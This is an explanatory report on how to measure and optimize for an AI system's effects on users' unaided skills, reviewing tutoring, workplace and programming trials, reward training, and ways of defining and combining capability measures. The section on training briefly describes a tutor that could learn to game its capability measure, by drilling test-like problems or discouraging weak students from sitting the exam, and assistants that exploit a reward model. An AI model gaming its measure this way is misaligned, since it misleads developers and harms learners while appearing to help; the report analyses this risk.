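# Measuring an AI system's effects on human capability well enough to optimize for them

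## Optimizing an AI system for what it does to people's abilities

An AI system's effect on human capability is how it changes what its users can do, especially without the system. A chatbot can teach someone to program, or it can write the programs for them so that they never learn. Developers mostly work to improve the quality of the help their systems give. Several research groups want them to optimize for users' abilities as well, which requires a number that developers can measure and increase.

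In experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), people did worse and gave up more often once they lost their AI assistant. Their paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, calls for systems that optimize for long-term capability and autonomy. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on short-term ratings favors instant gratification over long-term welfare. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) gives a safety reason for improving people's abilities, arguing that people and AI systems that improve each other should solve the problems of AI faster and more safely than self-improving AI systems would alone.

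### A trial in which practice and exam scores moved apart

In the fall of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave AI tutors to nearly a thousand mathematics students at a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes the experiment, which researchers in this field often cite. In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

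The classes differed only in what they used during the practice period. Some had their textbook and notes. Others had a laptop running GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in a plain chat window much like ChatGPT's. A third set had the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution, and teachers supplied it with the correct solution and common mistakes.

The textbook classes are the control group. Their scores estimate the counterfactual, which is what the other students would have scored without a chatbot. The estimate is only good if the groups were alike to begin with, and randomization made them comparable. The school fills its regular classrooms at random, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three conditions, within the limits of the timetable, so keen students could not choose the chatbot.

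An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, gives the scores as fractions of full marks:

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, average | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Plain chatbot, difference from control | +0.137 (+48%, d = 0.48) | −0.054 (−17%, d = −0.19) |
| Hint-giving tutor, difference from control | +0.361 (+127%, d = 1.26) | −0.004 (−1%, d = −0.01) |

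The practice column shows assisted performance, the quality of what people produce while the AI is available. The exam column is a first attempt at measuring unaided capability, what they can do without the AI. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school looking only at practice work might have concluded that both tools had dramatically improved learning.

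The *d* in the table is an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores among students). Effect sizes are easier to compare across tests than percentages, which depend heavily on where the control group started, and these students started low. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the class would move to about the 42nd percentile with a *d* of −0.19 and to about the 90th with a *d* of 1.26.

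The 17% loss is a rough estimate, and the working paper's standard error is consistent with a true loss between about 3% and 30%. The team's preregistered analysis, a simple comparison of group averages, gives a loss of 0.035 points, or about 11%. The hint-giving tutor had no detectable effect, but the data are consistent with a loss or gain of up to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

The message logs suggest that the plain chatbot hurt students because they copied from it. They mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer, and the chatbot's answer was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered their practice scores. If students had absorbed the faulty reasoning, we would expect those errors to carry over to the matching exam problems, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that they did. The hint-giving tutor removed both the copying and the errors, so we can't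 tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from the hints.

Psychologists distinguished between the two columns of that table long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new settings, and performance as what an observer can see during practice or immediately after it. Either can change without the other. In a 1930 experiment described in the paper, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to learn little. Once food appeared at the end, their errors fell to about the level of rats that had found food there all along. The opposite failure, in which performance improves with little lasting learning, matters more for AI. Practicing one thing over and over usually raises scores during the session, while spreading the practice out usually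 does more for long-term retention. An AI tutor optimized for practice scores would therefore favor the schedule that is worse for retention.

By this definition, the Turkish exam is an imperfect test of learning, because students took it right after practicing and teachers had written each exam problem to match a practice problem. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) lists other limits: one school, one subject, short-term outcomes, and a time when chatbots were a novelty.

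AI use can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then tested them without AI immediately and a week later. Students who had access to AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second. The gain lasted among those who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, however, so this contrast may partly reflect differences between the students themselves. Whether AI helps or harms learning seems to depend on the system's design and on the user, so developers have to measure the effect for each system.

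### Why ratings of answers miss the user

Chat assistants get much of their manner from a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the basic recipe. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It can now give any answer a score, the reward. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the assistant that makes the average of

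r(x, y)

as large as possible, where x is a prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. What matters here is whether the answer was any good, and what the developer has is a prediction of which answer a rater would have preferred.

The reward r(x, y) includes nothing about what happens to the person after the answer. Reinforcement learning in general can account for an action's consequences. In Lambert's example, a thermostat turns on the heater, the room warms, and the thermostat makes its next choice based on the new temperature. Standard training for assistants leaves this out, because the prompts come from a fixed dataset, each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. If an assistant gives a student a finished solution and the student can't solve the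 next problem as a result, the reward doesn't reflect that, because training includes neither the student nor the next problem. Developers can treat a whole conversation as one episode, which helps somewhat, but the conversation still ends long before next week's exam. Newer methods that reward an answer for passing an automatic check, such as having the correct result in mathematics, also leave out later effects on the person.

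The results from the Turkish students suggest that users' own ratings would not fill this gap. Students with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but thought they had learned about as much as everyone else. Those with the hint-giving tutor believed they had done better than the control group, but they hadn't. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time than the control group in return for an AI tutor. A thumbs-up at the end of the session would therefore have indicated a benefit to learning that did not show up on the exam.

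*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that the exchange might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe signs of distortion got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The paper allows that people may simply like to defer. It also doesn't study skill as such, and counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Still, the finding shows the same weakness in ratings as a signal, because users rate the response they got and are poorly placed to judge how it affected them.

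### An objective with the user's ability in it

The proposed alternative adds a term to what the developer maximizes. In its simplest form:

**objective = Q + w × ΔK**

Q is task quality, or how good the help is at the time, which is what current rewards try to capture. K is the user's unaided capability in some domain, and ΔK is the change in K that the AI system causes. The weight w is how much immediate quality the developer would give up for a unit of lasting ability.

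Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines ΔK as K₁ − K₀, a person's unaided capability after a period of use minus their unaided capability before it. The tool is removed for both measurements, and the testing includes delayed tests and unfamiliar problems. This is the right thing to measure in a person, but an objective also has to subtract any improvement that would have happened anyway, since teenagers get better at algebra over a school year with or without a chatbot. The objective should therefore be the skilling effect, which is people's unaided performance after using the AI for a time, minus what the same people would have managed had they never used it. Nobody can observe both in one person, which is why the control group matters so much. Fan also points out that usage logs, the data AI companies have most of, record tasks and outputs but neither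 K₀ nor K₁.

If the trial's practice result stands for Q and its exam result for ΔK, then at w = 1 the plain chatbot scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the textbook, because the practice gain outweighs the exam loss. The chatbot falls behind only when w exceeds roughly 2.5. That break-even weight is very uncertain, ranging from about 1.4 to about 12 over the exam losses that the data allow. The developer therefore has to settle the value of w to choose between the plain chatbot and the textbook, but not to choose between the plain chatbot and the hint-giving tutor, since the tutor does better at every positive weight.

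No experiment can determine the right value of w. A student learning algebra and a person filling in a tax form once a year need very different values, and for the tax form zero may be about right. But even someone who cares only about output has a reason to set w above zero. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who rely more on an AI as it performs better and lose skill as they practice less. In the model, assistance can raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would have been without the AI. A more capable AI can make this trap larger and prolong the period in which performance looks fine. This is a theorem about a model, and it doesn't establish how often this happens to real people.

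### Describing a trend, choosing a design, training a system

How accurate does a measure of ΔK have to be? It depends on what the developer does with it.

A measure needs the least accuracy when it is used only to describe a trend. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. A test that is too easy, or that covers only part of the subject, can still show a decline if it is wrong in the same way every quarter. But if the error changes over time, the trend can be misleading. For example, if more students secretly use a chatbot on unsupervised tests each year, scores can rise while ability falls. The study's findings therefore depend heavily on its use of differences in supervision.

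A measure used to choose between two designs must also be fair to both. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a later trial by members of the same research group, in which students in ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course with the same chatbot. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm adjusted the difficulty for the rest. The adjusted group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. That comparison would be more or less unaffected if the exam were too hard for everybody, but it would be biased if the exam happened to resemble the problems one group saw more often. Random error also matters with a difference this small, since a simple trial needs about 700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Still, the researchers had fixed both designs before the exam and had not arrived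 at either by searching for whatever raises exam scores.

Training is that kind of search. The algorithm tries many behaviors and reinforces the ones that score highest, and a behavior can score high because it helps people or because the measure errs in its favor. The more candidates there are, the more the top score tends to overstate the true effect. For example, if designs differ in their true effects with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the test adds random error of the same size, the higher-scoring of two designs will have a score that overstates its true effect by about 0.04 on average. With a hundred designs, the top score overstates the effect by about 0.18, which is as large as the exam loss in the Turkish trial.

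Larger samples reduce random error, but they don't fix a flaw in the test itself. In the Turkish trial, every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. That was a sensible choice for comparing three fixed tools, but a tutor trained to raise those exam scores could do so by drilling students on those practice problems, without making them any better at mathematics. It might also raise the average score by discouraging weak students from taking the exam. Training could produce either strategy without anyone designing it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Goodhart's law describes this tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

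Developers already face this problem with ordinary rewards. Lambert describes the usual precaution as a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from the model it started as, so that training stops before it reaches answers that merely exploit the reward model. With ΔK, the penalty could also hold back the intended change. If today's assistants do tend to hand over finished answers, a system that builds people's abilities may have to behave quite differently from the model that training starts with.

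## What counts as human capability

In the last section's objective, Q + w × ΔK, K stood for what a person can do without the AI. But people use "capability" for at least four different things, and the same AI system can raise one while lowering another. Test designers call the quality a test should measure, such as skill at algebra, its construct, and a developer has to choose a construct before anyone can judge whether a test of it is any good.

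### Four definitions

Unaided skill is the last section's K, or how well a person does the tasks in some domain with the AI removed.

Skill with tools is how well the person does those tasks with the tools they normally have. It describes what they can dependably do across many tasks, while assisted performance describes a single piece of work. Economists who study work often define skill without specifying the tools. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues borrow a definition of skills as "a worker's endowment of capabilities for performing various tasks", which fits a worker with or without a computer. They therefore split upskilling into completing tasks with the help of a technology and knowing enough to complete them without it.

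The economist Amartya Sen means something broader. Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as eating well, reading or taking part in local politics. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings that they could actually choose between, so it describes their freedom as well as what they achieve. Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) has a formula for it, which in slightly different notation is:

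**S = { f(c(x)) : x in X, f in F }**

X is the set of bundles of goods the person can obtain, and x is one of those bundles. The function c maps goods to their useful characteristics, such as the transport a bicycle provides. F is the set of ways the person can use those characteristics, and each f in F gives the resulting functionings. Someone who can't ride gets no mobility from a bicycle. An AI subscription adds to X, but F depends on what the person knows how to do with it, so S depends on both tools and skill. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen adds that the freedom that matters is the freedom to live in ways one has reason to value.

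In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who also developed this approach, distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities plus the social, political and economic conditions for using them. A journalist in a country that jails critics may have the internal capability for political speech but lack the combined one. Sen declines to fix a list of capabilities, but Nussbaum names ten central ones, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and argues that a decent society owes everyone a minimum of each.

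Flourishing is about how well a person's life is going. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) uses the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's definition, a state in which "all aspects of a person's life are good", including the person's surroundings. VanderWeele measures it in six domains. Five are ends in themselves: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and relationships. The sixth, financial security, is a means to the others.

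None of the six domains is a skill. A person who lost the ability to write could still score as high as before if the loss didn't hurt their health, income or relationships. Other theories would count the loss directly. The psychologist Carol Ryff's theory includes personal growth and mastery of one's environment, and Martin Seligman's includes achievement. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient, surveys these theories, finds no consensus, and settles for imperfect measures of things that most people agree make a life go well.

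The definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. For example, someone who has just moved to a country without speaking the language could rely on an AI translation app for a year, or they could take language classes.

| Definition | The app compared with the classes |
|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Worse, because the person learns less of the language |
| Skill with tools | Better at first, since the person can read leases and official letters from day one |
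| Sen's capability | Better for renting a flat or seeing a doctor, worse for jobs that require fluent conversation |
| Flourishing | Could go either way, depending on whether less stress over paperwork outweighs having fewer local friends |

Two developers could both truthfully say they were optimizing for human capability and still make different decisions about this app. One who had chosen unaided skill would redesign it to teach more and translate less, while one who had chosen skill with tools might leave it alone.

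### The consultants and the apprentices

Wiles and colleagues ran a randomized trial at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in the spring of 2024. Consultants, most of whom had no coding experience, worked on data science problems that the firm would normally give to a specialist. One group got GPT-4 through ChatGPT and a short training session on how to use it. The control group got a session on using Google and sites like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant got two tasks, chosen at random from three, and had 90 minutes for each. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own.

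The team randomized 986 consultants, of whom 573 began the experiment and 487 submitted both tasks. The abstract of the version in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026) gives a sample of 573, but the main results come from the 487. Losing half the sample after randomization can bias a trial if different kinds of people leave each group. An earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports no significant difference in dropout between the groups, and the main results held when the team allowed for possible bias from dropout.

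The consultants who used ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI. The control group averaged 63 points below these specialists on coding, while the ChatGPT group averaged 14 points below them.

Afterward, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows of data in Python and how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. The ChatGPT group did no better than the control group. The draft concluded that "little to no knowledge is retained", but the published paper says only that it found no evidence of better answers. The published wording is safer because five questions can easily miss a small gain, and the control group may also have learned something from working on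 the same problems with the whole web available. Before the experiment, consultants rated their own coding skills but weren't tested on them, so the trial can't show how much either group learned.

ChatGPT greatly improved the consultants' skill with tools but made no detectable difference to their unaided skill. BCG's own article about the research, by Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024), is titled *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*. The journal article, which shares many of the same authors, calls the upskilling "temporary". Each is right under its own definition of capability. To judge the effect on capability in Sen's sense, we would also need to know whether BCG would now put these consultants on data science projects, and whether the consultants would want that work.

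A trial with German apprentices had a more positive result. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues gave 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools either ChatGPT or a computer without internet access. Germany standardizes its apprenticeship curricula nationally, so the researchers could tell which tasks went beyond what the apprentices had learned. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two from beyond it. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *New Technologies and Productivity*, lists a limit of 20 minutes per task.

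Access to ChatGPT raised apprentices' scores by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond the curriculum, and by even more on the task within it. Part of the gain came from apprentices attempting problems they would otherwise have left blank. After each task, they answered, without AI, four questions about the material. Those who had used ChatGPT understood it at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks.

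The different control groups may explain some of the contrast with the consultants. Apprentices without ChatGPT couldn't look anything up, so the ChatGPT group's better understanding may partly come from having any source of information at all. The researchers chose this condition because apprentices take their vocational exams without internet access. The questions came immediately after each task and tested whether apprentices understood the material. A test of unaided skill would require apprentices to work alone on another task beyond their training, and the study didn't include one.

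Brosch and colleagues also cite a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' work most while they were using it, but only senior lawyers did better without it afterward. A developer comparing designs would therefore reach different conclusions about which lawyers the tool had helped, depending on whether capability was defined as performance with the tool or without it.

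### Is the tool part of the person?

There is a serious philosophical case for counting what people do with a chatbot as their own ability. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

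On this view, a test that takes away someone's AI is like a memory test that takes away Otto's notebook. We already accept the point for many tools. Employers don't test accountants without spreadsheets, and we would learn very little about how well a blind programmer programs by testing them without a screen reader. If people will have AI for the rest of their lives, testing them without it may only measure their skill in a situation they will rarely face.

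Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool, however. Otto always has his notebook with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts it automatically. They add, with some hesitation, that he also accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why he wrote it down. An assistant that someone consults all day could meet the conditions about availability, but ChatGPT could not meet them for the consultants, who had it for a few hours in an experiment. A chatbot's answer is usually something the user never knew, so it fails the last condition.

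Automatic trust is also risky when the tool makes mistakes. After the trial at BCG, consultants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve a set of problems. On all four problems that it couldn't solve, the ChatGPT group put its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, warns that employees may not know enough to check their work. Using a tool well therefore often depends on some unaided skill, because someone has to notice the errors. The danger was modest on these tasks, though, since consultants who had overestimated ChatGPT from the start still gained a great deal from using it.

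The other reply is that people lose access to tools. A company can raise its prices or have an outage, and an exam or an employer may forbid AI. Liu and colleagues found that people who lost their assistant after about ten minutes did worse than people who had never had one. But Brosch and colleagues cite a study in which customer support agents kept their productivity gains during AI outages. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible reason for the difference. They argue that people become competent by attempting, failing and revising, and that a tool that does this for them can match an expert's output while preventing them from becoming experts. A tool need not have this effect if the user still does that work.

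Developers don't have to settle the philosophy to make progress here. They could weight each skill by how often a person will need it. If p is the share of relevant situations in which the person has the tool, then:

**expected performance = p × skill with tools + (1 − p) × unaided skill**

If we treat the plain chatbot's practice gain and exam loss in the Turkish trial as changes in the two skills, the chatbot students come out ahead whenever p, the chance of having the tool, is above about 28%. This threshold is equivalent to the last section's break-even weight of 2.5, because w equals (1 − p)/p, the odds of having to manage without the tool. For someone who will have AI nine times out of ten, w is only about 0.11.

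The formula assumes that failure does the same harm with the tool as without it, which is often false. Pilots rarely have to land without their instruments, but they need to be able to. A developer would have to multiply the second term by how many times more harmful a failure is without the tool, and for some skills that would change the answer completely.

### Options that people decline

Sen's capability has an advantage over both kinds of skill because it includes access, ability and circumstances. It is also the hardest to measure, because observers see what people do, and the capability set consists mostly of things they could have done but didn't. In Sen's standard example, a fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but the fasting person could choose to eat.

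The same problem arises with AI users. Two programmers who let an assistant write all their code may have identical usage logs and produce work of the same quality, even if one chooses not to code by hand and the other no longer can. The second programmer has lost an option, but the logs won't show the loss until the assistant stops working. An exam without AI would detect it, but that exam tests only one option, under artificial conditions. It wouldn't measure whether either programmer could change jobs, or refuse to use the assistant without being fired.

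Researchers can find out what people are able to do partly by asking them. Health economists use a questionnaire called ICECAP-A to ask adults what they are able to have or do in five areas, including autonomy and achievement. Researchers could also offer people a real option, such as a job or a course that doesn't involve AI, and see who takes it up. But someone who declines may have been able to accept, so low uptake doesn't prove that the option was missing. Formal measures of human power are meant to calculate people's options from a model of the situation.

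Even with a complete list of a person's options, we would still have to decide how to value it. Ten new brands of chatbot would add ten options but very little freedom. If capability depends on what people "have reason to value", as Sen puts it, then counting options is not enough, and someone has to judge which ones matter.

### When people lower their aims

Letting users make that judgment is problematic because people's wishes change to fit their circumstances. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Sen had the same worry about measures of welfare, since people who have long been poor or mistreated may learn to be content with very little.

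Sen's evidence includes a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. A policy based on those answers would have sent doctors to the widowers, although widows there were generally worse off.

An AI system could produce the same pattern. Suppose a manager who used to take pride in writing speeches can no longer write one after two years of using a chatbot. If the manager now says that speechwriting was never important, a satisfaction survey will show no loss. The manager may know exactly what they can and can't do and not mind, unlike the Turkish students, who overestimated how much they had learned and could be corrected by a test.

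But people also give up aims for good reasons. Few people with a calculator miss long division, and a developer who withheld calculators to protect that skill would be imposing a preference that almost nobody has. Under Elster's distinction, a preference is adaptive if it changed because the option had gone, without the person deciding to change it. A developer could test for this by restoring the option, for example by offering the manager a free course and the time to take it. If the manager still isn't interested, we have much less reason to count the lost skill as a harm. The test is imperfect because relearning a skill is harder than keeping it, and the effort alone may put people off.

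### Combining abilities into one number

Whichever definition a developer picks, it will cover more than one ability. Training needs a single number, so something has to turn several scores into one. Suppose that two designs of a tutor leave students with these scores in two abilities, say calculation and proof, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Calculation | Proof | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
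|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Design B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The arithmetic mean, which adds the two scores and divides by two, puts A ahead, while the geometric mean, which takes the square root of their product, puts B ahead. Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained in calculation always makes up for a point lost in proof. The geometric mean depends on percentage changes instead, so the lower a student's proof score, the larger the gain in calculation needed to make up for losing a point in proof.

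The result depends on the weights as well as the formula. B wins on both means if calculation has a weight below about 44%, and A wins on both if the weight is above about 54%. The choice of mean determines the winner only between those two values, and equal weights fall in that range.

The scale can also change the result. Suppose both tests are true-or-false, and the scores above are the shares of answers that students know. If students guess the rest and get half of those right, A's raw scores become 0.95 and 0.70, and B's become 0.81 and 0.81. The geometric mean now puts A slightly ahead, at 0.815 to 0.81, only because the scores weren't corrected for guessing.

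The United Nations Development Programme faced this choice with its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by combining life expectancy, education and income. The economist Mahbub ul Haq created it for the first *Human Development Report* in 1990, with help from Sen, who was initially reluctant to reduce so much to one number. For two decades, the index was the arithmetic mean of the three components, each scaled from 0 to 1. The 2010 report kept the equal weights but switched to the geometric mean, so that high income could less easily make up for poor health.

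The economist Martin Ravallion described an odd consequence of the switch in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He calculated how much extra income would raise a country's index as much as one more year of life expectancy. The amount ranged from about 50 cents per person in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so a tiny rise in income increased it by a large percentage. A very poor country could let its health system collapse and still raise its index with a little economic growth. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi defended the new formula in *The HDI 2010* (2011), arguing that the index measures capabilities and that critics shouldn't read its trade-offs as prices for human life. That may answer the moral complaint, but an optimizer would still follow the trade-offs.

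An index of human capability used to optimize AI would have the same weakness. If the index is the geometric mean of two ability scores, raising one score from 0.05 to 0.10 improves it as much as raising the other from 0.45 to 0.90. A system trained on that index would concentrate on whatever people can barely do, and tests are often least accurate at the bottom of their range.

Ruan and colleagues propose an index for AI called return on flourishing. It is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

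**RoF = ΔF / C**

F is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, with weights that add up to 1. The paper warns against letting a gain in one dimension hide a serious loss in another, and it cites a benchmark of chatbot answers that uses a geometric mean for that reason. But a weighted sum allows such offsetting, so preventing it requires separate limits on how far any dimension may fall. Dividing the gain in F by cost can also favor projects that do less good. A project that raises F by 0.02 at a cost of 1 has twice the return of one that raises it by 0.10 at a cost of 10.

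The proposal also shows how much flourishing differs from skill. Ruan and colleagues describe flourishing partly in Sen's terms, as people's capacity to live lives they have reason to value, yet none of their six dimensions is a person's abilities or range of options. They present the framework as untested and say it isn't a ready-made reward function for AI.

### Who sets the weights

Ruan and colleagues call the weights "societal weighting preferences" and want people to specify them democratically. Today the developer would mostly make that decision, and it has an obvious conflict of interest. A company that wanted to release design A could report the arithmetic mean with equal weights without publishing any false numbers.

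Users could set their own weights. This is often the best answer for adults, but it works less well for children and for people whose aims may already have adapted to what the AI does for them. Schools and professional bodies could also set the weights, since they already decide how much each part of an exam counts. The essay in The Gradient suggests letting communities fit AI systems to their own values, which would give different weights in different places. That avoids the need for a global consensus, but it leaves open who speaks for a community.

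Nussbaum's approach would set a minimum for each ability that the weights could not override. If every student needs at least 0.5 in each ability, design A fails because its score in proof is 0.40, however high its score in calculation. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, but people may find it easier to agree on what is too little than on exact weights.

Sen would leave the weights to public discussion and doesn't expect it to produce a single set. People can often agree on a ranking without agreeing on the weights. If some parents want calculation to count for 20% and others for 40%, they should all prefer design B, whichever mean they use. If the parents' weights range from 20% to 70%, the two designs should be left unranked. That is acceptable when people are choosing between products, but a training algorithm needs a number for every case. A developer who trains on the index therefore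 has to pick weights that some of those parents would reject.

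## Testing what people can do without the AI

The most direct way to measure unaided skill is to test people without the AI. But a test only shows how someone answered certain questions on a certain day, so researchers have to infer the skill from those answers.

### From a task to a score

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

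Computer science courses usually test whether students can write code, read it, debug it and explain the concepts behind it. Shen and Tamkin left writing out of their quiz because a web search or an AI query can easily fix a slip in syntax. Their 14 questions, worth 27 points, therefore tested the skills needed to check AI-written code more than those needed to write code without help.

Keeping participants from using AI was harder. In the first pilot study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens. This kind of cheating can hide an effect, because control participants who practice with AI become more like the group that was given it. It can also make the assistant look more harmful than it is, because control participants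 who use AI on the test get scores that are too high.

A test without the AI should also match the test with it in every other way. Fan describes data in which students score much higher on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differ from the assignments in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

In the main trial, the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz, which is about 15% of the total. The paper gives 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The effect size is 0.74, but with 26 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The group with AI wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

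### From a score to an ability

The share of correct answers depends on the questions as well as the person. Item response models separate the two. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly as:

**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. Software estimates θ and b by finding the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

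With this model, researchers can give people different questions before and after they use an AI, as long as enough questions overlap to put both tests on one scale. Without it, people would have to answer the same questions twice, and some would remember them. An easy test can also hide a loss. Under the model's formula, someone who loses half a unit of ability drops from 50% to 38% correct on questions that match their starting level, but only from 95% to 92% on questions three units easier.

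The model assumes that answering one question doesn't help with another. In a pilot, Shen and Tamkin saw people scroll back and forth and find answers in the code of other questions, so they split the quiz into separate pages. The model also assumes that all the answers depend on a single ability, which is doubtful here. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code, perhaps because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. The same people would have shown a larger loss on a quiz with more debugging questions.

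### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended quality. Cronbach and Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that testers need this evidence whenever they have no fully adequate standard to check a test against. There is no such standard for whether someone understands code well enough to supervise an AI, whereas a spelling test can be checked against dictation.

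They test an interpretation by working out what else should be true if it is right, and then checking. Suppose that students who score high on a test also sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to students' career aims, so finding no such relation would make anxiety the better explanation. Similarly, a good quiz on Trio should predict who finds the bugs in a real Trio program and should not depend much on how fast people read English.

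In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A quiz could be a valid measure of debugging but not of programming. He names two main threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or too broad, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct.

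Those irrelevant influences can lower scores, as when difficult wording in a science exam hurts students who know the science but read poorly, or raise them, as when people have already seen the passage in a reading test. In research on AI, the most troublesome irrelevant influence may be motivation, because an assistant can change how hard people try as well as what they know.

### Three experiments on losing an assistant

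Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Each person worked through practice problems, with or without a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. People could skip any problem, and the researchers counted skips as wrong answers.

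| | People analyzed (AI, control) | Solved without AI (AI, control) | Skipped (AI, control) | d for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 120 | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.11 | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 308, 277 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.07 | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 85, 83 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.08, 0.01 | −0.42 |

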